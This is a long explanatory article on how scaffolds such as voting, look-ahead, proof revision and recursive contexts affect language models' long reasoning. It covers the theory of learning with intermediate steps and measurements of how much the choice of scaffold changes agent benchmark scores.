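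If a call is wrong once in 1,000 times, requiring a lead of two votes gives about a 35% chance of getting all million moves right, and requiring a lead of three gives a 99.9% chance. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps s, so the total computation grows in proportion to s·log s. Asking for several moves per call would take much more computation, because the chance that a whole sequence is right falls exponentially with its length.

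The scaffold also throws away replies that are in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens. Long replies often signalled confusion, and roughly one in ten replies longer than about 700 tokens was wrong. Discarding them helped mainly by reducing the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong.

Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model that does not write a long chain of thought before answering, and required a lead of three votes. The system completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error. This took at least 3.1 million calls, but few steps needed many more than three votes. Choosing this model saved thousands of dollars compared with the other proprietary models they considered.

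In a preliminary test, two runs on the same 10,000 steps shared no errors. But the full run included one step that took 18 votes. In the sample replies for that step, the model repeatedly misread which disk was on top of a peg. The right move won the vote, but a slightly stronger tendency toward the same mistake would have ruined the solution.

The prompt also contained the entire solution method, in two rules. The model moves the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move did not involve that disk, and otherwise makes the only legal move that leaves it in place. The model did not have to plan, remember earlier moves or divide the task into steps, and a short program could have followed the same rules. Meyerson and colleagues provided the method to test execution separately from planning, and they note that models often suggest it themselves. The result shows that a scaffold can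 make a small model follow a known procedure a million times without a mistake, but not that the model could find a procedure of that length for a new problem.

The computation is long because the scaffold starts each call from the position that the previous step produced, forming a single chain of a million steps. Voting keeps this chain correct but doesn't make it longer.

In a smaller experiment, the model had to divide the task itself. Some model calls split a multiplication problem into simpler parts, and others voted on how to divide it and combine the results. With enough votes, GPT-4.1 mini multiplied five-digit numbers perfectly and got 95% of six-digit multiplications right.

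### Steps that are wrong most of the time

MAKER depends on the right answer being the most common one at every step, and the Towers of Hanoi suits it unusually well. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, tried a similar voting scheme on Checkers Jumping, where two rows of n pieces have to change places by sliding and jumping. They also gave the model the solution method. The puzzle takes only (n + 1)² − 1 moves, but at some positions the model was wrong more than half the time. These are OpenAI's o4-mini's success rates over 50 runs:

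| Pieces per side | Moves | One call per move | With voting | With look-ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 76% |

The same voting scheme that can complete a million moves in one puzzle fails within 200 in another. Adding votes makes it less accurate at the hard positions. For example, if a model is right 40% of the time and its wrong replies agree, a majority vote among three replies is right 35% of the time, and among five, 32%.

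In the look-ahead version, the scaffold first asks for single moves. If the replies disagree, it asks the model for the next eight moves, starting from the current position and from the one before it, and combines the answers in a vote. A wrong move often leads to a contradiction a few moves later, so the model can correct it within the same reply. For GPT-5.2 with 15 pieces per side, look-ahead always succeeded, while voting on single moves never did. The hard positions also differ a lot from model to model, so a mixed group of models might solve some of them.

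### Checking and revising proofs

Instead of choosing among finished answers, a scaffold can have the model criticize and revise one. Revision can also do harm. If a fraction p of the first answers are right, and revision corrects a fraction r of the wrong ones and spoils a fraction d of the right ones, accuracy changes by

(1 − p)·r − p·d.

If revision corrects 20% of wrong answers (r) and spoils 5% of right ones (d), it raises accuracy by 7.5 percentage points when half the first answers are right, but lowers it by 2.5 points when 90% are. In tests by Yang, Li and colleagues, one round of revision raised DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score on mathematics from 76.7% to 80.0%, a difference of two problems. On tasks in simulated apps, where an agent can't undo its actions, having the agent review its own work every two steps lowered the score from 48.7% to 34.4%.

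Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, built such a scaffold for the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students with six problems that require full proofs. The model writes a proof and then tries to improve it. In a separate call, the same model reports errors and gaps without correcting them, and the scaffold sends the report back for another revision. The scaffold accepts a proof only after it passes five checks.

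Huang and Yang report correct proofs for five of the six problems with each of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5. All three models failed on the sixth. The first version of the experiment gave Gemini general hints for two problems, such as to use induction, but Gemini later solved both without hints. When each model instead wrote 32 proofs and selected the best, independent graders gave Gemini 31.6% of the points, Grok-4 21.4% and GPT-5 38.1%.

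The comparison does not hold the budget constant, because the scaffold repeats the whole procedure as often as necessary. Some of the gain probably comes from having more tokens for reasoning. Gemini almost always used up its 32,768 reasoning tokens on the first draft, and each revision gave it a new allowance and let it keep its earlier work. Thirty-two separate drafts also provide many more tokens, but none can build on another.

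*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger scaffold that was entered in the 2026 olympiad. It used three versions of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, two of which had extra training on proofs. In the first round, they wrote 384 proofs per problem. Two of the versions each judged every proof eight times, and the scaffold accepted a proof only if all 16 judgments gave full marks. Otherwise, it sent the most promising proofs back with criticisms for up to seven more rounds. Official graders awarded 30 of 42 points, one more than the gold-medal threshold. The run took 2.31 billion tokens and about 4,800 GPU-hours, although all the submitted proofs were available after less than a third of that.

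On 30 other problems, the number with an accepted proof rose from 13 in the first round to 23 after one round of revision, and then to 25. Sampling more first drafts from one version of the model helped much less. In a comparison that used a more lenient rule for accepting proofs, doubling the drafts from 128 to 256 raised the number of problems with an accepted proof from 13 to 14. Adding 64 drafts from a second version instead used about the same number of tokens and raised it to 15. It also raised the score for the top-ranked proofs from 135 points to 159, compared with 139 for doubling.

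The strict rule for accepting proofs also mattered. On a sample of 300 proofs, it accepted 1.1% of the incorrect ones and rejected 81.3% of the correct ones. Requiring only 14 of the 16 judgments to give full marks would have reduced false rejections to 59.4% but increased false acceptances to 17.0%. A false rejection does little harm here because the proof stays in the pool and can still be revised or submitted, while a false acceptance stops the search.

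Strict checking did not remove shared errors. One accepted proof had a clear counterexample, yet all three versions of Nemotron gave it full marks in all 24 judgments. At the olympiad, the scaffold's own judges and a separate jury of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 both estimated a total of about 32 points, and both gave too much credit to the same two proofs.

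## Whether trained models use this power

Most of the theorems so far show only that suitable weights exist. Training still has to find them, and the trained model has to keep following the procedure on inputs longer than any in its training data. In small models, written steps help training find the weights, and short contexts help the model keep following the procedure on longer inputs. The evidence on frontier models is more mixed, and much of it is dated.

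### Learning parity from answers or from steps

Suppose each training example contains 100 random bits, and its label is the parity of 20 of them, always at the same secret positions. There are about 5 × 10²⁰ ways to choose 20 positions. A model that has 19 of them right and one wrong predicts the label no better than chance. Gradient descent, the usual training method, improves a model through many small changes, each based on the average error over some examples. In this task, hardly any small change reduces the average error.

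Theorists study this problem with statistical query algorithms, which learn only from averages over examples. Hidden parity is hard for all such algorithms, and *Learning through Internalization* (2026) notes that theorists often take this as a sign of what gradient-based training can't do. The examples do contain enough information, since a program that treats them as a system of equations can find the secret positions from little more than 100 examples if the labels contain no errors.

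Intermediate steps divide the search into small parts. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gives an example with four secret positions among eight bits. The first intermediate token is the parity of two secret bits, the second is the parity of the other two, and the third combines them. Each token depends on only two others. Even 100 bits form only 4,950 pairs, and the right pair can be identified because its parity always matches the token. Kim and Suzuki proved in 2024 that transformers can learn hidden parity efficiently from such chains.

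The model may not need written steps after training. *Learning through Internalization* proves that a simplified one-layer transformer can first learn hidden parity with written steps and then, as training removes them, learn to answer directly. Some setting of the transformer's weights could therefore always give the answer without steps, although training on answers alone would not have found it efficiently.

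This argument doesn't apply to the parity of all the bits, which has no secret positions to find, but that task is still difficult to learn from answers alone. Hahn and Rofin traced the difficulty to a very steep error surface, where small changes to the weights can change the error a lot. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) proves a much better guarantee for learning this task with intermediate steps than without them.

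*Ceiling of a Task* (2026) compared several ways of training four-layer transformers on parity. Models trained with a chain of thought reached 100% accuracy at every length from 8 to 256 bits. Models trained only on final answers reached 66% at 8 bits and 50% at longer lengths, and replacing the steps with filler tokens did not help. But when the training targets included the running parity, models without a chain solved the task in 15 of 18 runs. The transformers could therefore compute parity in a single pass, but training only on final answers did not teach them to do so.

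The steps should also follow a consistent order across training examples. A hidden parity has many valid chains, because the model can combine the secret bits in any order. In *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026), transformers needed fewer training rounds to learn when every example used the same order than when the order varied.

### When training rewards only the final answer

Developers often train reasoning models with reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers and leaves the steps to the model. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) analyzes when this training teaches a model to reason step by step. The task it studies has two separate chains of n points each. The model gets a starting point and must name the end of that point's chain. A single forward pass can't do this for every n unless TC0 equals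 NC1, but a model can follow the chain by writing one point per token.

At the start of training, the model steps forward slightly more often than backward, and sometimes jumps to the other chain. If it starts far from the end, it will almost certainly jump between chains before it finishes, and after that it is equally likely to finish at either end. The reward is then almost no help in judging whether the earlier forward steps were good. If the model starts two steps from the end, a forward step clearly raises the chance of a reward.

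Ran-Milo and colleagues proved that a one-layer network with simplified attention learns to follow the chain in polynomial time if a fixed share of the training examples start near the chain's end. It can then solve examples of any difficulty. If every example starts at least a fixed fraction of n away from the end, the network's behavior hardly changes even after exponentially long training.

An experiment with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a general-purpose model with 3 billion weights, showed the same pattern. The task was to solve systems of equations in which some variables depend on others, and the test used problems of difficulty 15.

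| Difficulty of the training problems | Accuracy at difficulty 15 |
|---|---|
| 15 only | 52.9% |
| 1 to 15 | 96.2% |
| 1 to 10 | 91.6% |

Training only on very easy problems also failed. This kind of reinforcement learning builds on successes the model already achieves some of the time, so whether the model learns a procedure depends heavily on the mix of problems.

### Longer runs than in training

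Brösamle and Eckstein used their Sudoku task to compare a plain chain of thought with one that the model regularly replaces with a summary. They found that six layers were enough to learn the search with summaries. They then trained models of the same size to write the whole search as one chain, capping the training examples at lengths from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens.

Each of these models failed on puzzles that needed much longer chains than its training examples. The model with the 16,384-token limit also did badly on puzzles that needed chains well below that length. Training it for longer helped only partly. Increasing its numerical precision from 16 to 32 bits made almost no difference, but adding two layers fixed the problem. This fits Brösamle and Eckstein's own theorem, in which the network grows with the length of the chain, better than Merrill and Sabharwal's, in which the precision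 grows. The extra layers helped at lengths the model had trained on, but this doesn't show that they would help at much longer ones.

The larger summarizing model that could solve most of the hardest puzzles also solved 99.96% of 10,000 random ones. This model had to write more segments for a harder puzzle, but each segment looked like the ones it had trained on.

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer*, applied the same idea to a whole programming language. They designed a small Turing-complete language called MicroPy and trained a transformer with 59.5 million weights to execute it one step at a time, while PENCIL's deletion rule removed finished work. Each step either looks something up or rewrites an expression, with only a few kinds of each. They trained the model on random programs that ran for at most 128 steps. They tested it on human-written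 programs that copied and multiplied binary numbers or solved small satisfiability problems, and that ran for up to 7,552 steps.

The model predicted every token correctly in about 225,000 test steps. The researchers gave it the correct context at each step, but since it made no mistakes and always picked the most likely token, it would have produced the same runs if given its own output instead. The problems were small, with numbers of at most ten bits and formulas of at most four variables, and no prompt came close to filling the 4,096-token window. The result comes from a single training run and does not show that the model would stay correct at every length.

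### Recursion outside the training range

Short contexts may also change which rule a model learns. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained two six-layer transformers on the same calculations, such as add(square(double(2)), 1), which gives 7 if we keep only the last digit of each result. The recursive model solved each subproblem in a separate context, while the other processed the entire calculation as one long text.

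With enough data, both models were almost perfect on test problems that resembled the training problems, though the recursive model needed somewhat fewer examples. They performed differently on longer calculations.

| Length compared with the training limit of 595 tokens | Recursive | Plain chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 times | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1 to 1.25 times | 99.3% | 79.0% |
| 1.25 to 1.5 times | 99.3% | 24.5% |
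| 2 to 2.5 times | 98.6% | 10.6% |
| more than 5 times | 76.4% | 9.7% |

Random guessing would give the correct digit about 10% of the time. The recursive model's accuracy fell in the last row, where some individual contexts were also longer than in training.

The plain model had enough expressive power. Yang and colleagues prove that a transformer that sees the whole text can reconstruct the active context and imitate the recursive model, with only a fixed number of extra layers and a constant factor more weights. But it can learn shortcuts. In one experiment, the result of an inner calculation always equaled the final answer during training but not in the test, where the plain model's accuracy fell from 100% to 7.0%. It answered with the inner result 92.7% of the time. The recursive model, which could not see the inner result, scored 87.3%.

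A theorem in the paper makes this more precise. Suppose the plain model has learned a rule that fits all its training texts and is shorter than any rule that fits them using only the active contexts. Then the model handles some subproblem correctly inside a training text but gets it wrong when it appears alone. Otherwise, the same rule would also work on the active contexts, contradicting the assumption. The theorem also holds for other context managers, such as ones that show the model only a summary.

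Yang and colleagues planted the shortcuts themselves, so these experiments do not measure how often large models rely on similar ones. The scaffold's designer also knew exactly which text each subproblem needed, and a scaffold that hides relevant text could make the model perform worse.

### The dispute over Apple's puzzles

The best-known evidence against frontier models is *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, 2025). It tested models that write long chains of thought, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, on four puzzles of adjustable size. Accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain size in every puzzle. In the Towers of Hanoi, the models began to fail at seven or eight disks. Near that point they also started to write shorter chains of thought, although they had tokens left. Putting the solution method in the prompt did not help in this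 puzzle or in Checkers Jumping.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, blamed the design of the tests. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is also present. With six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people, the puzzle has no solution, yet the original study counted these cases as failures. Lawsen also argued that long move lists run into output limits, and that models often cut such lists short on purpose. When he instead asked for a program that solves the Towers of Hanoi with 15 disks, several models almost always wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran only a few trials.

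The objection about River Crossing is right, and Shojaee and colleagues dropped the impossible cases from a revised version. Output limits explain less of the failure on Tower of Hanoi. At Lawsen's own estimate of 10 tokens per move, the eight-disk solution takes about 2,550 tokens, far below the limit of 64,000. The revised paper also reports that the first wrong move usually came early, for example around move 40 of 255 with eight disks. Saving space would explain why a model stopped early, but not why it made illegal moves.

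Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro, asking for only a few moves at a time and starting each request from the current position. In Tower of Hanoi, the model still had trouble at around eight disks, so the length of a single reply was not the only obstacle. In River Crossing, it solved cases with 100 pairs and a boat for four. It also easily solved the three-pair puzzle with a boat for two, on which the models in Apple's study had mostly failed. The hardest cases were four and five pairs with a boat for three, which leave very few ways to cross.

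Supplying the method did not help with the Towers of Hanoi, and neither did splitting the task into short requests. MAKER combined both with voting and requests for one move at a time, and a small model completed more than a million moves. No experiment has removed these features one by one to show which matter most.

### Carrying out a known procedure

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* separates execution from planning by giving the model a list of words with a number for each. In every turn, the model receives one of the words and has to add its number to a running total. This requires no planning and no recall of facts from training. Without a chain of thought, Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns fewer than half of its runs were still error-free.

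Because errors accumulate, a small improvement in accuracy per step can let a model complete much longer tasks. If errors are independent, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete about 69 steps without error in half of its runs. At 99.9% accuracy, that rises to about 690 steps.

The models also became less accurate over successive turns. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the earlier turns to contain more or fewer wrong totals. With a fully correct history, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, so length alone reduced accuracy. Adding errors lowered it further. Larger models were no less sensitive to earlier errors, but models that reasoned before each answer were unaffected. In a single reply, DeepSeek-R1 could carry out over 100 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 more than 2,100.

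A constant error rate per move can also look like a sudden collapse in accuracy, because every extra disk in the Towers of Hanoi doubles the number of moves. With one error per 200 moves, success would fall from 53% at seven disks to 28% at eight, 8% at nine and less than 1% at ten. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested this explanation by giving models an explicit rule for each move, and found that the decline in accuracy fitted an accumulation of small random errors. By contrast, *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) found sharp collapses on nine families of puzzles, and attributed them to models' limited ability to track a puzzle's state.

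Random errors are probably not the whole explanation. In Apple's study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks, but only after move 100 with 10. A constant error rate per move would not produce this difference. DeepSeek-R1 also still failed with random sampling turned off. In Checkers Jumping, the errors that Pushkin and Abbé found clustered at a few hard positions.

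A test from October 2026 shows that newer models can still fail at long deductions. In *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog*, Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim (2026) gave eight models sets of facts and rules written in Prolog, a programming language for logic. A rule might be that p(X,Y) holds if q(Y,X) and s(X) hold. The model had to decide whether a given statement follows from the facts and rules, so guessing is right half the time. The depth of a problem is the length of the longest chain of rules in the proof.

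Most of the models scored close to chance beyond depth 10. Claude Opus 4.7 kept up with GPT-5.5, the best model, until depth 12. GPT-5.5 remained highly accurate up to depth 16 but fell to 67% at depth 20. As the problems got harder, several models answered more often that the statement could not be proved. At depth 22, GPT-5.5 correctly rejected 84 statements, but it named the missing fact in its reasoning summaries in only 34 cases.

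Depth understates the work, because a proof branches and needs every fact and rule in the prompt. At depth 22 the typical prompt has 62,000 tokens, so the model probably has to check thousands of facts and rules. To separate the effect of depth from that of prompt length, Al-Negheimish and colleagues asked four open-weight models questions of different depths about the same programs, each about 2,600 tokens long. Greater depth made the task harder, with average accuracy falling from 85.5% at depth 0 to 68.3% at depth 10. Length also made it harder, since the same models had scored 99.1% at depth 0 with a prompt of only 133 tokens.

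These results do not cover GPT-6 Astra or any later model. Astra did far better than GPT-5.5 on chains of lookups without written steps, so it would probably do better on these proofs too. The 2025 failures at eight disks are an even poorer guide to current models, because the number of steps differed a lot between models within that year.

### Missing ability or missing help

A model may fail because it lacks an ability or because the prompt or scaffold did not elicit it. Researchers can test which explanation is right by changing one part of the setup at a time.

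| Change | What an improvement would suggest | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Supply the method | the model could not find the method | no gain on two of Apple's puzzles |
| Ask for a program | the model knows the method but can't reliably write out every step | success with 15 disks, in a few trials |
| Restart from the current position | a long text was the obstacle | Gemini 2.5 Pro still had trouble at about eight disks |
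| Correct the earlier errors | the model's own mistakes misled it | partial recovery in the running-total task |
| Allow more tokens | the model ran out of room | open for the Prolog test |

The Towers of Hanoi results suggest that the models of 2025 knew the method but could not carry it out reliably in one long reply. Shojaee and colleagues reject the use of programs in such tests because they want to measure reasoning, and a program would do the steps for the model. That is reasonable for testing what the model can do alone. But a model that writes a correct program has shown that it understands the method, and a scaffold that runs the program makes up for the unreliable execution.

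The Prolog failures are harder to interpret. Most models had a limit of 64,000 output tokens, and Al-Negheimish and colleagues acknowledge that a higher limit might help, but only the Qwen3.5 models failed mainly by running out of tokens. The others stopped writing longer chains as the problems got deeper, much like the models in Apple's study. An ordinary Prolog interpreter solves even the largest problems in half a second, so giving the model that tool would reveal little about its own reasoning.

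A more informative scaffold would store the unproved statements and have the model apply one rule per call. If the model then solved problems at depth 22, that would show it could already perform the individual reasoning steps but had trouble keeping track of them in one long text. If it often misapplied single rules even in a short prompt, storing the statements for it would not be enough.

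## How far scaffolds move benchmark scores

Every agent benchmark tests a model and a scaffold together. Researchers measure the scaffold's contribution by running the same model on the same tasks with different scaffolds. With recent models, switching between two well-built general scaffolds usually changes the score by a few percentage points, which is often no more than the difference between two runs of the same setup. But some combinations of model and scaffold differ by 10 to 30 points, and token use can differ far more.

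### Comparing a swap with a rerun

Models choose tokens partly at random, so an agent that solves a task on one run may fail it on the next. Most scaffold comparisons run each combination only once, which makes this variation indistinguishable from an effect of the scaffold. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) therefore repeated many of their runs without changing anything.

One study tested seven models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from software projects, using three scaffolds. Claude Code and OpenCode have tools for searching and editing files, and they summarize the history when it grows too long. mini-SWE-agent offers only a command line and never shortens the history. On the 45 hardest tasks, rerunning the same model and scaffold changed the outcome of 13% of tasks (the median over pairs of runs). Switching scaffolds also changed 13%, and switching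 models changed 26%. Scores changed by less than these percentages because newly solved and newly failed tasks mostly canceled out.

The table gives the number of hard tasks solved in each run for four of the models.

| Model | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 38 | 37 | 36, 37 and 36 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 and 27 | 21 and 20 | 24 and 23 |
| HY4-Preview | 21 and 24 | 26 and 24 | 23 and 24 |
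| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 11 and 11 | 15 and 13 | 11 and 10 |

With 45 tasks, a real difference of 13 points would be statistically significant only about half the time. Liu and Han therefore also ran four models on 445 easier tasks. This gave twelve comparisons, each between two scaffolds running the same model. In eight of them, the 90% confidence interval excluded a difference of more than 5 points. Averaged over the four models, the scores of Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points, although Claude Code sends about 20 times as much fixed text with every step.

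A single run can still be misleading on a set of this size. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, all three scaffolds scored within 0.2 points of each other in the first run. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a gap that would have counted as significant on its own. Over both runs the gap was 1.8 points, and no difference was significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

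Liu and Han found some real effects, but these depended on the model. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other two scaffolds on the easier tasks. The likely cause is a limit on reply length. When a reply hit the limit, Claude Code asked the model to continue, but OpenCode did not. This ended 34 OpenCode runs, 33 of which failed. Raising the limit increased successes on the affected tasks from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts, which is suggestive but not conclusive. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, however, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard tasks.

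### Similar scores at very different cost

Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, tested two models in three scaffolds on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, where agents work in a computer terminal. They ran each combination once.

| Scaffold | Qwen 3.6 Plus: score | Tokens per solved task | MiniMax M2.5: score | Tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 28,000 | 38% | 37,000 |
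| OpenHands-SDK | 50% | 841,000 | 46% | 843,000 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 1,148,000 | 46% | 1,547,000 |

The largest difference in score was 8 points, with a 95% interval from 0 to 18. The paper's breakdown of failures lists one or two fewer solved tasks for four of the six combinations, which would make the largest difference 10 points. OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose. The number of turns was similar, so OpenCode must have used far more text per turn, although part of the gap may come from differences in how the scaffolds count tokens.

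*The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) reports an even larger ratio for a single programming task. A model with 27 billion weights used 17,416 tokens to complete it in one scaffold and 2,418,828 in another, 139 times as many.

Such ratios overstate the difference in price because an agent resends most of its history at every step, and providers charge less for text they have just processed. When Liu and Han applied the actual prices, the most expensive scaffold cost between 3% and 300% more than the cheapest, depending on the model and tasks. The scaffold with the least fixed text was not always the cheapest. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent took 141 steps, compared with 104 for Claude Code, and used the most tokens because its history grew with each step.

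Arjmandi (2026), in *Harness or Model?*, found no clear advantage in running a model in its own company's scaffold, which is tuned to that model, over a neutral one called deepagents. The test used 80 private tasks, each run twice per setup. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 48.8% in Anthropic's scaffold and 50.0% in deepagents. GPT-5.5 solved 55.6% in OpenAI's scaffold and 54.4% in deepagents. The 95% intervals for the differences are wide, from 10 points worse to 7.5 points better for Anthropic's scaffold and from 4.4 points worse to 6.9 points better for OpenAI's.

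An average difference near zero can combine larger effects in opposite directions. With Opus 4.8, Anthropic's scaffold was 9.0 points behind on the 61 tasks from software projects and 23.7 points ahead on the 19 programming-contest problems. These differences nearly cancel when weighted by the number of tasks. Arjmandi chose this split after seeing the data, so the pattern needs a new test. The 80 tasks also included unusually many on which the two companies' systems had disagreed in an earlier screening, so they do not represent ordinary work.

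*SWE-Test* (2026) provides a counterexample. Each task is to find an input that makes a program take a particular branch. Kimi-K2.6 scored 16.7% in its developer's scaffold and 3.7% in the neutral Terminus 2. The corresponding scores for Qwen3.7-Max were 13.3% and 0.0%. Kimi-K2.6 made more tool calls in Terminus 2, so a lack of activity does not explain its lower score there.

METR, an organization that evaluates AI agents, had been measuring the time horizons of new models with the scaffolds ReAct and Triframe. Its *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared these with the two vendor scaffolds. Each model had the same token budget in every scaffold, 8 million for Claude Opus 4.5 and 16 million for GPT-5. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code still seemed to be improving with more tokens at 8 million, so METR repeated that measurement with 32 million. The vendor scaffolds made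 no significant difference, according to a commenter on the forum post *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*.

### Where the largest differences come from

The largest effect in a preregistered comparison comes from Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*. GAIA is a set of questions for a general assistant, which has to search the web, read files and combine what it finds. Starace tested five models on 53 questions at Level 1 and 86 harder ones at Level 2, with three attempts per question and three scaffolds:

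- ReAct, in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting
- Planner-Actor-Rater, in which the model plans, carries out and reviews the work in separate roles
- Planner-then-executor, in which the model writes a plan and then follows it from a fresh prompt

On Level 2, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 84% with Planner-Actor-Rater and 56% with ReAct, a gap of 28 points. These scores exclude attempts that failed because of a software error at the model provider, which mostly affected the two planning scaffolds. If those attempts count as wrong, the gap is 14 points.

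The tools also differed. ReAct had a web browser but no text editor, while the two planning scaffolds had a search tool and an editor. In Starace's regression, the two planning scaffolds helped Opus by nearly the same amount, so the tools may account for much of the 28 points. Even with identical tools, though, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 86.0% on Level 2 with planner-then-executor and 75.2% with Planner-Actor-Rater.

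A similar figure for customer-service tasks has much weaker support. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) ran three models in the four scaffolds that come with τ-bench. Changing the scaffold moved one model's score by as much as 0.267, which is four of the 15 tasks. They ran each combination of model and scaffold only once. None of the differences was significant, and the researchers estimate that chance variation was about as large as the spread.

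Some large differences in score come from the adapter that connects a scaffold to the benchmark. Liu and Han cite Claw-SWE-bench, where the scores of five scaffolds using the same model spanned 27.4 points. One scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a complete one. A comparison using the minimal adapter would mainly have measured the adapter's quality.

No one has identified the cause of some other gaps. In *ANCHOR* (2026), a benchmark of programming tasks with constraints to follow, GPT-5.4-Mini scored 58.5% in OpenCode and 30.8% in Cline, a drop of 27.7 points, while DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 10.5 points higher in Cline than in OpenCode. The paper reports no significance tests, but these results suggest that neither scaffold is better for every model.

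### Dividing up the variance

Researchers often summarize such experiments by the share of the variation in outcomes that each factor explains. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, ran three open-weight models in three scaffolds on 642 programming tasks, with one counted run for each combination. These are the percentages of tasks solved:

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode | Average |
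|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6 | 96.6 | 96.4 | 96.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5 | 96.0 | 97.7 | 97.1 |
| Inkling | 89.9 | 84.1 | 91.6 | 88.5 |
| Average | 94.3 | 92.2 | 95.2 | 93.9 |

Each run counts as 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. When a fraction p of runs succeed, the variance is p(1 − p), here 0.939 × 0.061, or about 0.057. The share due to the model is the average squared difference between each model's average and the overall average, divided by this variance. The differences are 2.3, 3.1 and −5.4 percentage points, and their average square is about 0.0015, or 2.6% of 0.057. The same calculation for the scaffolds gives 0.3%.

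Dan and colleagues calculate from the full data that the task explains 32% of the variance, the model 2.7% and the scaffold 0.3%. Another 0.4% comes from particular models suiting particular scaffolds. The remaining 65% combines chance with more specific effects, such as a model doing well on one task in one scaffold. These can't be separated because the data include only one run for each combination of task, model and scaffold.

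The average scores in Pi and OpenCode are 3 points apart, even though the scaffold explains only 0.3% of the variance. Its share is small because the outcomes of individual runs vary so much. The share also depends heavily on which models and scaffolds the researchers included, although adding or removing one doesn't change how the other systems work. Based on the scores in the table, removing Inkling would reduce the model's share to about 0.06% and the scaffold's to 0.03%, a ratio of about 2 to 1 instead of 9 to 1. If we instead added a fourth scaffold in which every run failed, perhaps because the model couldn't open the project's files, the scaffold would explain about 80% of the variance.

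Other studies disagree on whether the scaffold or the model affects scores more. In the τ-bench experiment, the scaffold explained 2.9% of the variance and the model 0.8%. In Agents' Last Exam, which Liu and Han also cite, scores spanned 4.9 points across five scaffolds with one model, and 16.8 points across twelve models in one scaffold. The wider range across models may be partly due to comparing more of them.

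In *Just a Wrapper?*, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analyzed the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which reports accuracy and cost for many agents. They found that scaffolds explained more of the variation in accuracy than models did, after controlling for cost and benchmark. In some cases, switching to a specialized scaffold gave the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the price. But controlling for cost credits a scaffold for being cheap, and it probably removes part of the difference between models, because stronger models tend to cost more. An analysis of the same data without that control could reach a different conclusion. Most scaffolds on the leaderboard also appear on only one benchmark, which makes it hard to separate their effects from those of the benchmark.

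*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) used the results of individual tasks from the same leaderboard, without controlling for cost. It found about even odds that average performance varies more between models than between scaffolds. However, it estimated an 84% probability that changing the scaffold affects which tasks get solved more than changing the model does.

### Whether rankings survive a change of scaffold

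If a scaffold helped every model equally, it would change the scores but not the ranking. Hardy and colleagues measured how far this holds. For two scaffolds tested on the same n tasks, they define the reliability of a ranking as

(M + T/n) / (M + T/n + S + E/n).

Each letter stands for a variance. M measures how much the models differ on average, T how much those differences depend on the task, S how much they depend on the scaffold, and E the remaining variation. A reliability near 1 means that the two scaffolds rank the models almost identically, and a reliability near 0 means that one ranking barely predicts the other. As the number of tasks grows, the reliability approaches M/(M + S), so adding tasks doesn't remove the effect of the scaffold. If M and S are equal, for example, the limit is 0.5.

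Across nine benchmarks, the estimates ranged from 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web, which tests web browsing, to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research. The 95% intervals are wide, from 0.004 to 0.577 for the lowest estimate and from 0.631 to 0.947 for the highest. Each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds, so the data provide little evidence about scaffolds in general.

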